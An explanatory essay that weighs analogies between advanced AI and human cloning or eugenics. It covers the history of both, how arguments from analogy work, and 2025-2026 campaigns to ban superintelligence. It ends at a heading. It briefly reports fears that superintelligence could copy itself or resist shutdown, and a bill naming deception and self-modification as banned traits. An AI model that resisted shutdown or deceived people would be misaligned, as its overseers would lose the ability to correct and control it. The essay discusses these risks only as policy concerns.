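# Comparing advanced AI to human cloning and eugenics: what the analogies claim and why they are disputed

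## What is being compared, and how an argument from analogy works

People who argue about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to human cloning (making a genetic copy of a person) or eugenics (trying to improve a human population by influencing who is born), but they do so for opposite purposes. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) lists human cloning, human germline engineering and eugenics among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing, and wants it to make the same choice about AI that surpasses people. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025) calls the ambition to replace biological humans with digital beings "digital eugenics" and finds it widespread in Silicon Valley.

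Aguirre treats eugenics as something people gave up, while Torres treats it as something people have taken up again in a new form. They do not quite contradict each other, because they mean different things by "eugenics" and argue for different kinds of conclusion.

### Cloning and germline editing

In debates about humans, "cloning" nearly always means somatic cell nuclear transfer, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cloning*. A scientist removes the nucleus, which holds most of the DNA, from an egg cell and replaces it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell from the animal to be copied. An electric current starts the egg dividing. The resulting embryo has the same genes as the donor of the body cell, except for a little DNA that comes from the egg's mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy.

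Ian Wilmut and colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used this method to make Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from a body cell. They took the nucleus of a mammary gland cell from a six-year-old Finn Dorset, a white-faced breed, and put it into an egg from a Blackface ewe. The lamb had a white face, like the Finn Dorset. Until then biologists had believed that a specialised cell, such as a skin or liver cell, could not return to an unspecialised state. When the team announced the birth in February 1997, people immediately asked whether someone would clone a human being.

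Dolly the sheep was a rare success. *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, a book chapter on human cloning, reports that the team began with 277 eggs and that embryos began to grow in 29 cases. The researchers implanted these in surrogate mothers, and one healthy lamb was born in July 1996, a success rate of about 3 percent of the implanted embryos. The odds were no better by 2010. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* puts live births that year at 1 to 3 percent of transferred animal embryos, and cites a survey of cattle studies in which a median of 44 percent of the clones had defects. It is part of a report that opposes cloning children, but these numbers come from the experimental literature. No one has yet shown that a cloned child exists, and anyone who tried to clone one at those odds would have had to expect many miscarriages and quite possibly a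 sick baby.

"Human cloning" can mean either reproductive cloning or research cloning. Reproductive cloning is meant to produce a baby. In research cloning, scientists make the embryo in the same way but never place it in a womb. At about five days, when the embryo has 125 to 225 cells, they take stem cells from it, which destroys it. Tissue grown from these cells would match the patient who supplied the nucleus, so the patient's immune system would be less likely to reject it. Some people call research cloning "therapeutic cloning", but critics object to that name because no therapy exists yet.

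The moral objections differ too. Someone who believes a five-day embryo has the full rights of a person may think research cloning is worse than reproductive cloning, because it involves deliberately killing embryos. Someone who sees the embryo as only a cluster of cells may not object to research cloning but still recoil from cloning a child. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning, but research cloning went ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a team at the New York Stem Cell Foundation Laboratory with creating, in 2011, the first two stem-cell lines from human embryos made by nuclear transfer. Anyone who says humanity gave up human cloning can therefore only mean reproductive cloning.

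Cloning copies an existing set of genes, whereas germline editing alters the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so that the resulting person's descendants inherit the change. Most countries prohibit the use of germline editing in reproduction, explicitly or by implication, but in November 2018 it emerged that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had edited human embryos to disable a genetic pathway that HIV uses to infect cells. Three babies were reportedly born from those embryos.

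### Eugenics from Galton to 1945

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in a book of 1883 (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science) and defined it as "the science of improving stock" (quoted in the Eugenics Archive). The historian Diane Paul reconstructs the reasoning behind it in *Genetic Engineering and Eugenics* (2001). Darwin's contemporaries believed that natural selection constantly improved plants and animals. They feared that medicine, sanitation and charity had stopped it in civilised countries, while the least capable people had the largest families. They reasoned that if talent and character were inborn, the population would get worse unless someone deliberately selected who had children.

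Positive eugenics meant encouraging people with prized traits to have children together, and negative eugenics meant discouraging or preventing other people from having children. Galton thought positive eugenics was far more important. He proposed dowries for gifted young women and attractive houses at low rents for promising couples, and hoped these marriages would eventually produce a new and superior race.

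Governments mostly pursued negative eugenics. American county fairs held "Fitter Family" contests, where judges scored families much as they scored livestock, but the serious harm came from sterilisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), American officials judged the poor, the mentally ill, drunkards and anyone they labelled "feeble-minded" unfit to reproduce. Women suffered most. Much of the science was wrong, since many eugenicists believed that poverty, vagrancy and prostitution were inherited traits. Eugenics still drew support from across the political spectrum. The American geneticist Hermann Muller wrote to Stalin in 1936 to recommend artificial insemination for eugenic purposes, and named Lenin as an example of a man worth breeding from.

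*Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics* (Paul, 2016) cites the historian Mark Largent's figure that two-thirds of US states passed sterilisation laws. Its survey of newer scholarship dates the height and decline of the eugenics movement later than popular histories, which tend to put the height in the early 1920s and the decline soon after. Most of the world's sterilisation laws date from the 1930s or afterwards. The Great Depression won over some doubters, who saw that sterilising people could save public money, though older historians thought it had discredited eugenics.

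Nazi Germany took eugenics furthest. German scientists and policymakers had visited the United States to learn from its methods. After the Nazis took power in 1933, they sterilised people by force, banned marriages between certain groups, encouraged births with "Aryan" traits and killed patients in institutions whom they called "unworthy of life". They sent disabled people, homosexuals, Roma, communists and Jews to concentration camps, and they murdered about six million Jews, with the health of the German population as a stated purpose. After the war, eugenics societies around the world changed their names, but several US states did not officially end the involuntary sterilisation of "feeble-minded" women until the late 1970s.

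### Two meanings of one word

Told this way, eugenics is something governments did to people by force, which is the narrow sense of the word. The broad sense covers any attempt to improve the human stock, including choices parents make freely about their own children.

Some routine practices are eugenics in the broad sense but not in the narrow sense, because nobody is forced to take part. Many prospective parents now test a fetus for genetic disorders, or test embryos made by in vitro fertilisation and implant only those with the genes they want. According to estimates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 80 to 90 percent of parents end the pregnancy when a test finds certain disorders. Some philosophers accept the term "eugenics" for these practices and defend them. Nicholas Agar used the name "liberal eugenics" in a 2004 book, and its advocates say that it differs from the old programmes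 because it serves the child or the family instead of the state, leaves the decision to parents, allows for different ideas of a good life and rests on better science.

Cloning itself can count as eugenics in the broad sense. The New Atlantis report classifies one imagined use, copying a parent so that a child escapes an inherited disease, as "negative eugenics", and another, copying someone with excellent genes, as "positive eugenics". Aguirre's examples are therefore not entirely separate precedents.

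The choice of sense also decides who counts as a eugenicist. Galton coined the word, but his dowries and cheap rents forced nobody, so much of his work would not be eugenics on the narrow reading. Paul's 2016 essay gives a clearer example in Paul Popenoe, an American eugenicist who opened a marriage-counselling institute in Los Angeles in 1930 and later endorsed the Nazi sterilisation law. Historians writing in the 1960s and 1970s described the institute as a departure from eugenics, because counselling was neither racist nor coercive and kept up with the science. More recent historians describe it as eugenics carried on by gentler means. They had some new evidence, but Paul attributes part of the change to a shift in what historians mean by "eugenics".

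The usual histories of eugenics also leave out some visionaries. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane disparaged the eugenics movement in 1923 as crude and slow, and predicted that science would reach the same aims by growing embryos from selected parents outside the womb. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that powerful intellects would join in a network and eventually leave the body behind. Paul thinks this utopian strand is much closer in spirit to today's hopes for genetic engineering than the sterilisation campaigns were. A critic looking for the ancestors of today's AI enthusiasts would do better to start with these men than with the sterilisation laws, but they belong to the history of eugenics only in the broad sense of the word.

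Paul argues that most accounts stick to the sterilisation laws and the Nazis because this version suits both enthusiasts for genetic engineering and its critics. Enthusiasts can say that they are obviously not Nazis and that the lesson of the past is to keep the state out of reproduction. Critics can link a new technology to people everyone abhors. In 1969 the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer could still cheerfully call genetic engineering a "new eugenics", and an opponent had to explain what was wrong with it. By 2001, Paul found, calling a practice eugenics amounted to denouncing it, and few critics felt any need to say which of the wrongs of eugenics they meant.

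In *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2011) doubts that free choice separates the new eugenics from the old as cleanly as its defenders say. He criticizes the bioethicists John Harris and Julian Savulescu, who hold that parents morally ought to have the best child they can but that the state should not make them. Sparrow argues that if the best child is the one with the best prospects in society as it is, then parents in a racist and sexist society ought to choose white boys, and nearly all parents in any one environment ought to aim for the same genes. He adds that if having better children is a duty, then it is good to persuade other people to do so, as the eugenics societies of the early twentieth century set out to do.

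Savulescu holds that people should respond to prejudice with social reform, not genetic selection. Sparrow replies that this puts a social goal above the advantage of the individual child, and that the old eugenicists reasoned the same way. His argument applies to Harris and Savulescu because both judge actions by their consequences, but he allows that it may not apply to other defenders of parental choice, perhaps including Agar. His remark about the eugenics societies is historical, so it applies more widely: if much of the movement worked by persuasion, force cannot be what made it eugenics.

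Aguirre's example of eugenics holds up best in the narrow sense, because state programmes of forced sterilisation have largely ended. In the broad sense, humanity has hardly given up eugenics. Torres's argument needs the broad sense, or an even broader one, because it concerns what people in the AI industry hope for, not forced sterilisation.

### How the argument works

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the disputed case the target. Here the sources are cloning and eugenics, and the target is AI, though writers mean different kinds of AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which already exist. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Aguirre prefers "superhuman general-purpose AI", arguing that general-purpose systems already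 exist and only their level of ability is in question. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, and an argument for never building it does not by itself apply to a chatbot.

Stripped down, an argument from analogy goes like this:

1. The source has features A and B, and it also has property Q.
2. The target has features A and B.
3. So the target probably has property Q.

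An argument from analogy does not guarantee its conclusion, and nobody has found a rule for telling good arguments of this kind from bad ones by their form alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews the attempts to find one. Counting similarities, the obvious method, fails because many similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion.

The strength of an argument from analogy depends on whether the similarities are relevant to the conclusion, as a case from pharmacology shows. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure similar to morphine's (feature A) and made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before (feature B). Morphine also kills pain (property Q). Schaumann guessed that meperidine would too, and tests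 on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people proved him right. The guess was a good one because a drug's structure has much to do with its effects, and the curled tail was a sign that the two drugs acted on the body in the same way. An irrelevant similarity, such as both drugs being white powders, would not have made the argument stronger.

The philosopher Mary Hesse made this a requirement in 1966. She distinguished the similarities between source and target from the relations within the source that connect A and B to Q. She held that the relations within the source must be causal, meaning that A and B must be among the reasons for Q.

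Her condition is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too. The inference was reasonable, even though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore proposes two looser conditions. First, the source must have a clear connection between the shared features and Q, such as a cause or a proof. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy, meaning a difference that would break the connection.

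Bartha's second condition helps separate relevant objections to comparisons with AI from irrelevant ones. Sheep are animals and AI models are software, but for most purposes that difference doesn't matter. If laboratories gave up cloning children because there was little demand for it, then the demand for AI is an important difference.

An analogy also needs less similarity to support a modest conclusion than a strong one. Some analogies are meant to show that a conclusion is probable, and others only that it is worth considering. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid listed what the other planets have in common with the Earth and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might support life.

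### Four claims in the comparisons

When someone says that AI is like cloning or like eugenics, the sentence can carry any of four claims:

1. AI can be refused, because people refused human cloning and abandoned eugenics.
2. AI is wrong for the same reason that cloning or eugenics is wrong.
3. The pursuit of AI comes from the same ideas as eugenics.
4. AI would do the same harm.

A reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest. They also call for different evidence.

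The claim that AI can be refused has a modest and an ambitious form. The modest form is that a technology is not certain to go ahead just because it has clever and determined backers. One clear case of refusal is enough to support this, and the case need not resemble AI very closely. The ambitious form is that people could stop AI in particular. To support this by analogy, the arguer must explain why people stopped an earlier technology and show that the same reasons apply to AI, which a list of abandoned technologies does not do.

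The claim that AI is wrong for the same reason is a moral argument, so the link between A, B and Q is a principle instead of a cause. The arguer has to name that principle, and for eugenics there are several candidates, which lead to different lessons. If the wrong lay in coercion, the lesson is that the state should keep out; the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Paul quotes, concludes that politicians should not regulate reproductive technology at all. If the wrong lay in ranking human lives, or in letting a few scientists decide what counts as a good one, the lesson may be that the state should step in. Applied to AI, the same history would therefore support either opposing regulation or advocating it, depending on the principle chosen. Cloning raises a similar problem. An objection based on miscarriages and sick children loses force if the technique becomes safe, as the New Atlantis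 report concedes, but an objection to choosing a child's genes at all does not.

The claim about shared ideas is a historical claim, though people often present it as an argument from analogy. Two movements can resemble each other because one grew out of the other, or because both answered an old wish to improve human beings. To find out which, one needs to know who read, taught or funded whom. Even if one movement did grow out of the other, that would not settle whether the later one is good or bad. Galton and his followers Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher developed statistical techniques that, as Paul notes, scientists still use, and people don't reject statistics because of this origin.

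The claim that AI will cause harm as eugenics did is a prediction that depends on how the harm would occur. Eugenics hurt people because officials with power over them acted on false beliefs about heredity, and those hurt were mostly poor women, disabled people and minorities. Someone who expects the same from AI has to say who would hold that kind of power and over whom. The fear that machines will replace everyone is a different prediction, since eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to prevail over others.

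## Human cloning and eugenics as evidence that a technology can be refused

Some of the people building advanced AI think superintelligence is coming whatever anyone decides. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has known the chief executives of the big AI companies for years. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, a radio interview from October 2025, he says they usually tell him in private that superintelligence is more or less inevitable, and so dangerous that only they can build it safely.

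If superintelligence will be built anyway, an executive who builds it adds little to the danger, and may even reduce it by getting there before someone more careless. That excuse fails if people can refuse a technology, and opponents of superintelligence cite human cloning and eugenics to show that they can.

### The belief that whatever can be built will be built

The everyday form of the belief is that somebody will build any technology that is possible and would bring profit or power. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture, which the Oxford researcher Sandberg quotes in *Differential Technology Development*, is that unless scientific and technological development "effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could provide.

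Bostrom's prediction that technologies will arrive is conditional on research and engineering continuing. He means development as a whole, so the prediction still applies if only one technology is banned. If every country outlawed human cloning but otherwise carried on with biology, his conjecture would still imply that someone will eventually be able to clone people.

Bostrom also sets no date for his conjecture. Sandberg's examples include the mechanical programmable calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s, most of which was not built until 1991. A refusal could last as long as that delay without contradicting the conjecture, and less than thirty years have passed since Dolly the sheep was announced.

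The conjecture also does not require anyone to use a capability. On Sandberg's reading, a civilisation has a capability if it could use it when someone needed or wanted to. Scientists have cloned several kinds of mammal and made cloned human embryos for research, so humanity may already be close to being able to clone a child, though no one is known to have done so. Sandberg adds that one person or a small group wanting to use a capability may be enough, and mentions He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos without state oversight.

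Cloning and eugenics therefore cannot refute Bostrom's claim. They can only count against the cruder belief that people build every profitable technology fairly soon, whatever the objections. The executives' argument depends on that cruder belief, because even if superintelligence were certain to arrive in two hundred years, nobody would have a reason to build it this decade.

### Grace's list

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made the case for restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022 (Grace, 2022). She was writing for people who already feared that AI could cause human extinction. In her experience, most of them dismissed slowing it down as futile or extreme, while working hard to make a godlike machine safe, which she considered at least as ambitious.

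She begins by pointing out that people build hardly any of the machines they could build. Most, such as a machine that spreads caviar on roads, would be worthless, so nobody has to ban them. She argues that superintelligence would also be worthless if it would probably destroy the world when its owner asked it to do something, and that people would then have no underlying economic incentive to build it. She acknowledges the objection that the people in charge may be wrong about the danger, or may expect the rewards to come long before the harm.

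Grace lists technologies that she guesses would be worth a lot of money, but where concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed research or uptake. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs and large parts of medical research. Human cloning and the genetic manipulation of humans appear as a single entry. She calls them a notable example because, as far as she knows, countries have barely pursued them, even though they would make those countries more competitive and there has been no explicit coordination.

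On coordination, Grace argues that large numbers of people often end up not doing something without any treaty, in reply to those who think slowing AI would take a miraculous agreement among all the world's governments. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to. Many people think Victorian clothes look better than modern ones, but almost nobody wears them in the street, because it would now be weird. Cloning could be like either case. If people avoid it because of a shared norm, a norm might also restrain AI, but if they avoid it because they have no use for it, the example is less helpful, since a great many people want what AI companies sell.

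Grace's list is evidence that people slow technologies down, but much weaker evidence that they give them up, since two of its examples, nuclear power and genetically modified food, are in commercial use. She also doesn't think all the restraint was wise. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She argues that people often choose caution over a valuable technology, even when the caution is probably excessive.

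Grace also argues that the economic incentives to develop a technology can be weak even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. She guesses from cases like this that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Penicillin is evidence that useful things don't always get built at once. But penicillin was neglected, while companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

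### Aguirre's two versions

The February 2024 revision of Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, which first appeared in November 2023, lists cloning, germline engineering, eugenics and advanced bioweapons among the technologies that humanity has given up. This is a bolder claim than Grace's, which was only that people had slowed such technologies.

In the longer version of March 2025, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) says that governments can impose "clear limits, lines we won't cross, and things we simply won't do" on AI, as humanity has already done for eugenics, the bioengineering of humans, nuclear technologies, weapons in space, weapons of mass destruction and processes that damage the environment. This list no longer names cloning, though "the bioengineering of humans" presumably includes it. The claim is also milder. Nobody has given up nuclear technology, so the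 new list can only show that people put limits on technologies, some of them absolute. This suits Aguirre's proposal to cap the computing power that goes into AI and keep building AI tools below the cap.

In a footnote, Aguirre returns to cloning and observes that no military has raised an army of cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, though it is probably possible. He concedes that militaries chose not to do this and nobody had to stop them, and that the record of preventing a major power from getting a technology it strongly wants "isn't great". He therefore thinks that China and the United States must each decide independently that they do not want superintelligence, and only then agree to check on each other. If he is right, the precedent of cloning will help only after someone has persuaded both governments that they do not want superintelligence.

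Of the three advocates, only Aguirre mentions eugenics, which fits poorly in a list of refused technologies. Sterilisation is a simple operation that doctors still perform, and governments forced it on people for decades before ending their programmes. Eugenics is therefore evidence that a society can abandon a harmful practice backed by laws, money and respectable scientists, but not that people can hold back from something before they have tried it, which is what Aguirre wants for superintelligence. He also warns that going back is extremely hard once developers have deployed an AI system and others can match it.

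### Tegmark's argument, step by step

Tegmark gives the fullest version of the argument from cloning. The host of The World asked him whether regulation was even possible any more, and he answered that history refutes the idea that people will build anything that brings enough profit and power. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Cloning people, and improving the clones' DNA, would have made someone a great deal of money.
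2. In the 1970s scientists and the public discussed it, found it disgusting and feared that humanity could lose control over its own species.
3. They stigmatised it and eventually banned it, and today nobody meets a human clone in the street.
4. So people sometimes stop a technology that would have been very profitable.
5. Superintelligence would also bring profit and power, and nobody has built it yet.
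6. So people can stop superintelligence.

The first four steps are a counterexample to the belief that people build every profitable technology, but only if the first step is true and human cloning would be profitable. Tegmark offers little support for that step. He asks the host to imagine how much money someone could make from a million improved copies of him, but does not say who would pay for them or who would raise a million children. Sandberg thinks the restrictions on reproductive cloning succeeded "simply because the demand for the technology is very low". If so, cloning was possible but not profitable, and someone who believes that all profitable technologies get built can accept the rest of Tegmark's story without changing their mind. The first step is therefore the weakest, and it concerns only cloning, not how closely cloning resembles AI.

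In the 1970s no one could clone a mammal from a body cell, and Dolly was still two decades away, so the public was rejecting the million improved clones before anyone could make them. Superintelligence is similar in one respect, because nobody has built it yet, and Tegmark says this is the perfect time for safeguards. But it is easy to turn down a product that no one can make. AI companies already earn money from the models that they hope to develop into superintelligence, and they would have to give up the next step in an existing business.

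### Possible, likely and lasting refusal

Tegmark ends his argument with "We can do it again." He could mean only that superintelligence is not inevitable. A listener could also take him to mean that an attempt to stop it would probably succeed, or that the refusal would be permanent.

The weaker conclusion is well supported, and it does not depend on cloning. In 1995 the United Nations issued a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people. Sandberg recounts that the International Committee of the Red Cross praised it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before anyone had used it in battle. Interest in blinding lasers seems to have been low, so a sceptic could raise the same objection as with cloning. That objection is harder to make about chemical weapons, which states have acquired and used. Sandberg still judges that the treaty and its enforcement organisation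 keep them far less widespread than they could be.

A list of successful bans is not enough to support the stronger conclusion, because it leaves out the failures. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry, but people eat it now. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but computer code was too easy to copy and carry abroad. Decades of global effort have not stopped people from making and taking illegal drugs. After comparing such cases, Sandberg finds that none of the bans was completely effective, but concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement.

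A violation would also matter more with superintelligence than with cloning. When He Jiankui broke the norm against editing embryos, the authorities imprisoned him and the norm survived. If the people campaigning against superintelligence are right about the danger, a single violation could kill everyone. To meet their standards, a refusal of superintelligence would have to be much stricter than the refusal of cloning or germline editing has ever been.

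How long a halt must last depends on its purpose. Grace complains that people who worry about AI tend to treat a temporary halt as worthless. For her, slowing AI down includes halting some kinds of work until researchers are confident that it is safe. Sandberg favours what he calls differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. A delay of twenty years could be enough for this. Bostrom's conjecture concerns only what people will eventually be able to do, so it is compatible with such a delay, but it is a serious objection to the hope that a ban will keep superintelligence out of reach permanently while the rest of science continues.

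### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Both kinds of refusal now have organised support. Tegmark gave his interview a week after the release of the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, describes it in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely and the public widely consents. Because the prohibition has conditions for ending, it is a moratorium. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, along with more than 800 other prominent people. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points to the political range of the supporters, from Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice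 to Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, proposing a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would pause other advanced AI only until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the senator's office calls the "corporate death penalty".

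Superintelligence is much harder to define than a cloned child. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, defines it as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which many people would call AGI. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. To the extent that this is true, the bill would require people to withdraw something they already use, and reproductive cloning is no precedent for that.

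The bill also has powerful opponents. The same week, Roll Call reports, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders called for a ban again in a Senate speech after the November elections, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". In Britain, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban proposed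 by the MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that this was not the right approach.

By then some of the industry was also asking for restraint. Roll Call describes calls from industry and government in September 2026 to pause the most advanced AI development. The Associated Press named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI as tech leaders at odds with Trump, who was resisting calls for more government oversight. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill. Technology executives also urged the United Nations to act, according to the headline of *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). World leaders at the UN called for reining in the AI race. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

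An executive who asks for a slowdown can hardly claim that slowing down is impossible, but people still dispute whether everyone else would slow down too. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Grace's example of cloning is relevant to this worry because she says that countries held back from it without an explicit agreement. However, the example can reassure only people who think that countries wanted to clone humans in the first place.

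### Why the campaigners prefer weapons treaties

The 2026 campaigns make little use of cloning. The announcement from Sanders's office does not mention it, and neither do Miotti and Browne. All of them draw comparisons with nuclear weapons instead. Sanders's office likens the proposed prison terms to existing penalties for developing nuclear weapons unlawfully. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, puts the risk of extinction from AI "on par with nuclear war" on the front page of its website, *Superintelligent AI*. Browne thinks superintelligence would be worse in one way, because a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down.

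Other advocates of a treaty add chemical and biological weapons. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites all three kinds of weapons treaty as precedents for checking that countries comply. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt, also names the Montreal Protocol, the agreement against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

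These campaigners need a model of enforcement, which weapons treaties provide and widespread disgust at cloning does not. Miotti argues that building advanced AI, like building a nuclear weapon, takes a large industrial process that outsiders can trace. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines for producing them, and satellites can photograph the data centres. He warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make such monitoring impossible within a few years. The agreement outlined in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would recognise a right to carry out limited cyber and military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed.

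The nuclear comparison avoids the objection that there was never any demand, since governments badly wanted nuclear weapons, but it has its own weakness because several governments built them. Scher describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as roughly a bargain in which the nuclear states keep their weapons, while other countries go without and may use nuclear power in return. If superintelligence would be deadly in anyone's hands, a treaty that left it to a few countries would have failed. Miotti observes that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945, but this is a record of not using a weapon that already exists. For superintelligence, the campaigners want the result seen with cloning, where nobody is known to have produced a child at all. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons may be the closest precedents, since they ban the development and stockpiling of weapons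 that some countries had wanted, though the biological treaty has no means of enforcement. Scher asks his listeners to conclude only that people have done similar things before "to some extent", and warns them against treating an agreement on superintelligence as something normal.

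## What stopped human cloning and state eugenics, and whether it applies to AI

No treaty forbids human cloning the way treaties forbid chemical and biological weapons. Governments tried to write one in the early 2000s and failed, and most American states have no law against cloning a child. Yet no cloned child is known to exist, and the law cannot be the whole reason. Whether the other reasons could also hold back superintelligence depends on what they were.

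### The debate of the 1970s

Tegmark says that scientists and the public discussed human cloning in the 1970s and recoiled from it. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan, quoted in The New Atlantis, confirmed the discussion, saying after Dolly the sheep was cloned that people had already anticipated and discussed all the arguments in the 1970s. But some prominent biologists of the time favoured cloning. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested in 1966 that clones would communicate and cooperate more easily because their brains would be alike, and that family life would improve if an older clone taught a younger copy. In 1972 Robert Sinsheimer, who had welcomed a "new eugenics" in 1969, wrote that cloning could perpetuate "the finest genotypes that arise in our species".

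Nobody had to decide whether to allow human cloning while it was still impossible. In the mid-1970s scientists agreed to halt some experiments, but these involved splicing DNA from different organisms, not cloning. A few countries, such as Germany, outlawed human cloning around 1990, but most bans came after Dolly the sheep was cloned.

Tegmark is therefore right about when the discussion took place but dates the decision too early. The early debate may still have helped, since politicians in 1997 could use arguments that scientists and philosophers had developed twenty years earlier.

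### The response to Dolly

Politicians reacted quickly. *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* reports that the US president denounced human cloning as "morally unacceptable". Britain's fertility regulator soon announced that clinics would need a licence to use cloning and that it would not issue one for treatment. The regulator relied on a 1990 act, which Parliament passed before anyone could make an embryo this way. The Pro-Life Alliance, a pressure group opposed to cloning and the destruction of embryos, went to court to argue that the act did not cover cloned embryos. A judge agreed in November 2001, and within weeks Parliament passed a new act that made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman.

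Many other countries also passed laws but disagreed about research cloning. A Canadian senator said in 2004 that the "immense majority" of countries with recent laws banned both reproductive and research cloning. *Variations and voids*, a review from the same year, quotes the remark but notes that Britain had just granted its first licence for research cloning.

In 2001 the UN General Assembly began work on a convention against reproductive cloning, which hardly any government wanted to defend. The convention failed because countries disagreed about whether it should also ban research cloning, as a group that included Costa Rica and the United States wanted. In 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question for two years, according to a UN press release. A year later the committee gave up on a convention and settled for a declaration.

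The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 countries were absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. It asks states to outlaw all types of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. In the meeting record (United Nations, 2005), the British representative called it a "weak, non-binding political statement". China, India, France and Britain all opposed cloning children, but they voted against the declaration because they feared its wording could be read as a ban on research cloning too. Singapore's representative said that countries still unanimously wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but complained that others had "hijacked" the effort.

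The vote supports Grace's remark that countries held back from cloning without explicit coordination. Governments that opposed cloning children could not agree on a treaty against it because some insisted on also banning a second activity that others wanted to keep. The Sanders bill runs a similar risk by adding "precursor characteristics" to its ban on superintelligence, since some people who would outlaw superintelligence do not want to outlaw systems they already use.

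### The missing American ban

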